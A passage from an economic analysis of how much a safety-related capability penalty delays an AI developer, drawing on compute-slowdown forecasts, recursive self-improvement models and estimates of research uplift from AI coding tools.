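A doubled compute requirement may behave differently from a fixed drop in score, because the resulting lag depends on why progress sped up. If the scaling slope k stayed at 0.168, the two rates imply that g rose from 8 to 60, and the lag from a doubled requirement fell from 4.0 months to 2.0. If k had doubled instead, every increase in effective compute would have produced twice the gain in capability. The doubled requirement would then reduce capability by twice as much, but the frontier would also gain capability twice as fast, so the lag would stay the same.

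Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but this doesn't show whether those models use compute more efficiently, gain more from each increase in compute, or both.

### A slowdown in compute

Slower progress has the opposite effect. The slowdown model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* starts from an equation for the time horizon:

growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

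All growth rates are logarithmic, and γ is about 0.45. The model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. After a short adjustment, growth in algorithmic efficiency becomes proportional to growth in the compute spent on experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon.

If halving compute growth also halved the rate of software progress, every lag in the basic formula would double. With g = 30, ln(g) would fall from 3.4 to 1.7, and a doubled requirement would cause a lag of 4.9 months instead of 2.4. If software progress instead stayed at sixfold a year, the lag would rise only to 3.2 months. Which figure is closer depends on whether ideas or experiments limit software progress. When the researchers included human staff as well as compute, halving compute growth reduced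 horizon growth by about 45 percent, which gives a lag of 4.4 months.

The researchers used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test the assumption that γ is constant. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, although it flattened somewhat among the largest models. They don't consider this evidence decisive.

In OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025, compute growth slows from about 2028. Applied to that forecast, the model projects that the first AI system with an even chance of completing tasks that take a person a month will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes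 place after the slowdown.

Allowing for the flattening lengthens the delays. The milestone of one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability, for example, slips by seven years instead of two. All these dates depend on a year-old spending forecast, and the paper describes the scenario as mainly illustrative. The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers speed up progress without any growth in compute.

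### When the safer model does the research

The lag can grow if a developer uses its penalised model to help design the next one, because a weaker model slows the research. A developer that progresses 5 percent more slowly than the frontier makes 11.4 months of frontier progress every 12 months, so it falls another 0.6 months behind each year. A starting lag of 2.4 months would grow to 5.4 months after five years.

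Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong this kind of feedback is. They ask when better AI models could keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in staff or compute. In their model, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year
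- the increase in research effort from each additional ECI point, which is largely unknown
- the ECI points gained per unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute, about 6.5

Each ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. Studies in early 2025 had found no clear benefit, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 ECI points since then. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the feedback over that period was probably well below the 15 percent threshold.

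The same model shows whether a penalised developer's extra lag levels off. At 9 percent per point the product is about 0.56, so every month of lag in capability eventually costs another 0.56 months through slower research, which itself slows research further. If the product f is below 1, the series has a finite sum:

eventual lag = starting lag / (1 − f)

In the model, the extra lag levels off because ideas get harder to find. A rival that is ahead faces harder problems, so the slower developer's growth rate recovers. The table applies the formula to a doubled requirement, which has a starting lag of 2.4 months.

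| Research uplift over 16 ECI points | Basis | Product f | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | Low end of a METR survey of technical workers | 0.14 | 2.8 months |
| 2× | High end of the same survey | 0.28 | 3.4 months |
| 4× | Anthropic's engineers | 0.56 | 5.6 months |
| 8× | Hypothetical | 0.84 | 16 months |
| 12× or more | Hypothetical | 1 or more | Grows without limit |

An initial slowdown of 5 percent is plausible. A lag of 2.4 months is about 2.9 ECI points, so with a twofold uplift the developer does 12 percent less effective research. If software progress slows by the same percentage and supplies about half of the growth in log effective compute, the overall pace falls by 6 percent.

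These lags assume that the developer learns nothing from its rivals and that the penalty reduces research ability as much as general capability. The second assumption may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that the wider economy needs. A safety measure that weakens only legal advice would do little to slow the developer's research, while one that weakens programming could slow it more than we would estimate from a general capability index.

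The 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. The slope of 6.5 comes from a regression across many models, so it is probably too high, like the earlier estimate of k from all models. Ho and colleagues find an average slope for Llama models of only 4.0 to 4.9 points on the ECI, which would raise the threshold to between 20 and 25 percent. But they also estimate that software progress is sixfold a year instead of threefold, which raises the return to research from 1 to 1.6. With both changes, the threshold is 12 to 15 percent. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

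The feedback appears to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Both figures measure use rather than results. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

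Other parts of the research process may limit the effect. Human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If coding and review each took half the original time and AI made coding eight times as fast, the whole process would be only 1.8 times as fast. A safer model that coded 10 percent more slowly would then slow the whole process by about 1 percent. Experiments that need scarce compute could limit the feedback in the same way.

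Agents may also run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging fruit. If a safer agent and an unpenalised one can make the same easy improvements, the penalty reduces research progress only slightly.

A developer could avoid the feedback by using an unpenalised model for internal research and releasing only the safer one. But the internal model would have the flaws the safety measure was meant to remove, and it would be helping to build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that securing and monitoring AI systems becomes much more important once they can fully build their own successors.

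### Past human level

If AI systems fully automate AI research, the pace could change far more than it did in 2024. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would increase a millionfold in the first year after full automation if developers go as fast as they can. He equates this with about five years of progress at the usual rate.

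He also estimates that once AI systems match the best humans, each tenfold increase could let a developer run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. The standard deviation here measures how much people in the same profession differ in skill. In a profession of 2 million people, someone 2 standard deviations above the median ranks about 50,000th, and someone 4 above ranks about 63rd.

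The figure of 1.2 comes mostly from comparing successive models. GPT-4 did about 1 standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams, using perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about 1 standard deviation on competitive programming and mathematics. Greenblatt gets higher estimates from the link between brain size and IQ (2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase) and from the Go program AlphaGo Zero (2 to 4). He puts "huge error bars" on the result and warns that extra ability might bring sharply diminishing returns beyond the human range.

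On these estimates, doubling the requirement would leave a developer with 28 percent fewer copies, each 6 percent slower and 0.36 standard deviations less able. If everyone shares the improved algorithms, the safer developer's effective compute also grows a millionfold in the year, and the lag is 12 × log₁₀(2) / 6 = 0.6 months, or 18 days.

The result is very different if each developer depends on its own model for research. Suppose the leader fully automates its research 2.4 months before the safer developer does. In that time the leader's effective compute grows 17-fold. When the safer developer reaches full automation, it is still 2.4 months behind, but the gap in effective compute has widened from 2-fold to 17-fold. The leader can then run nearly four times as many copies of its model, each about 30 percent faster and 1.5 standard deviations more able.
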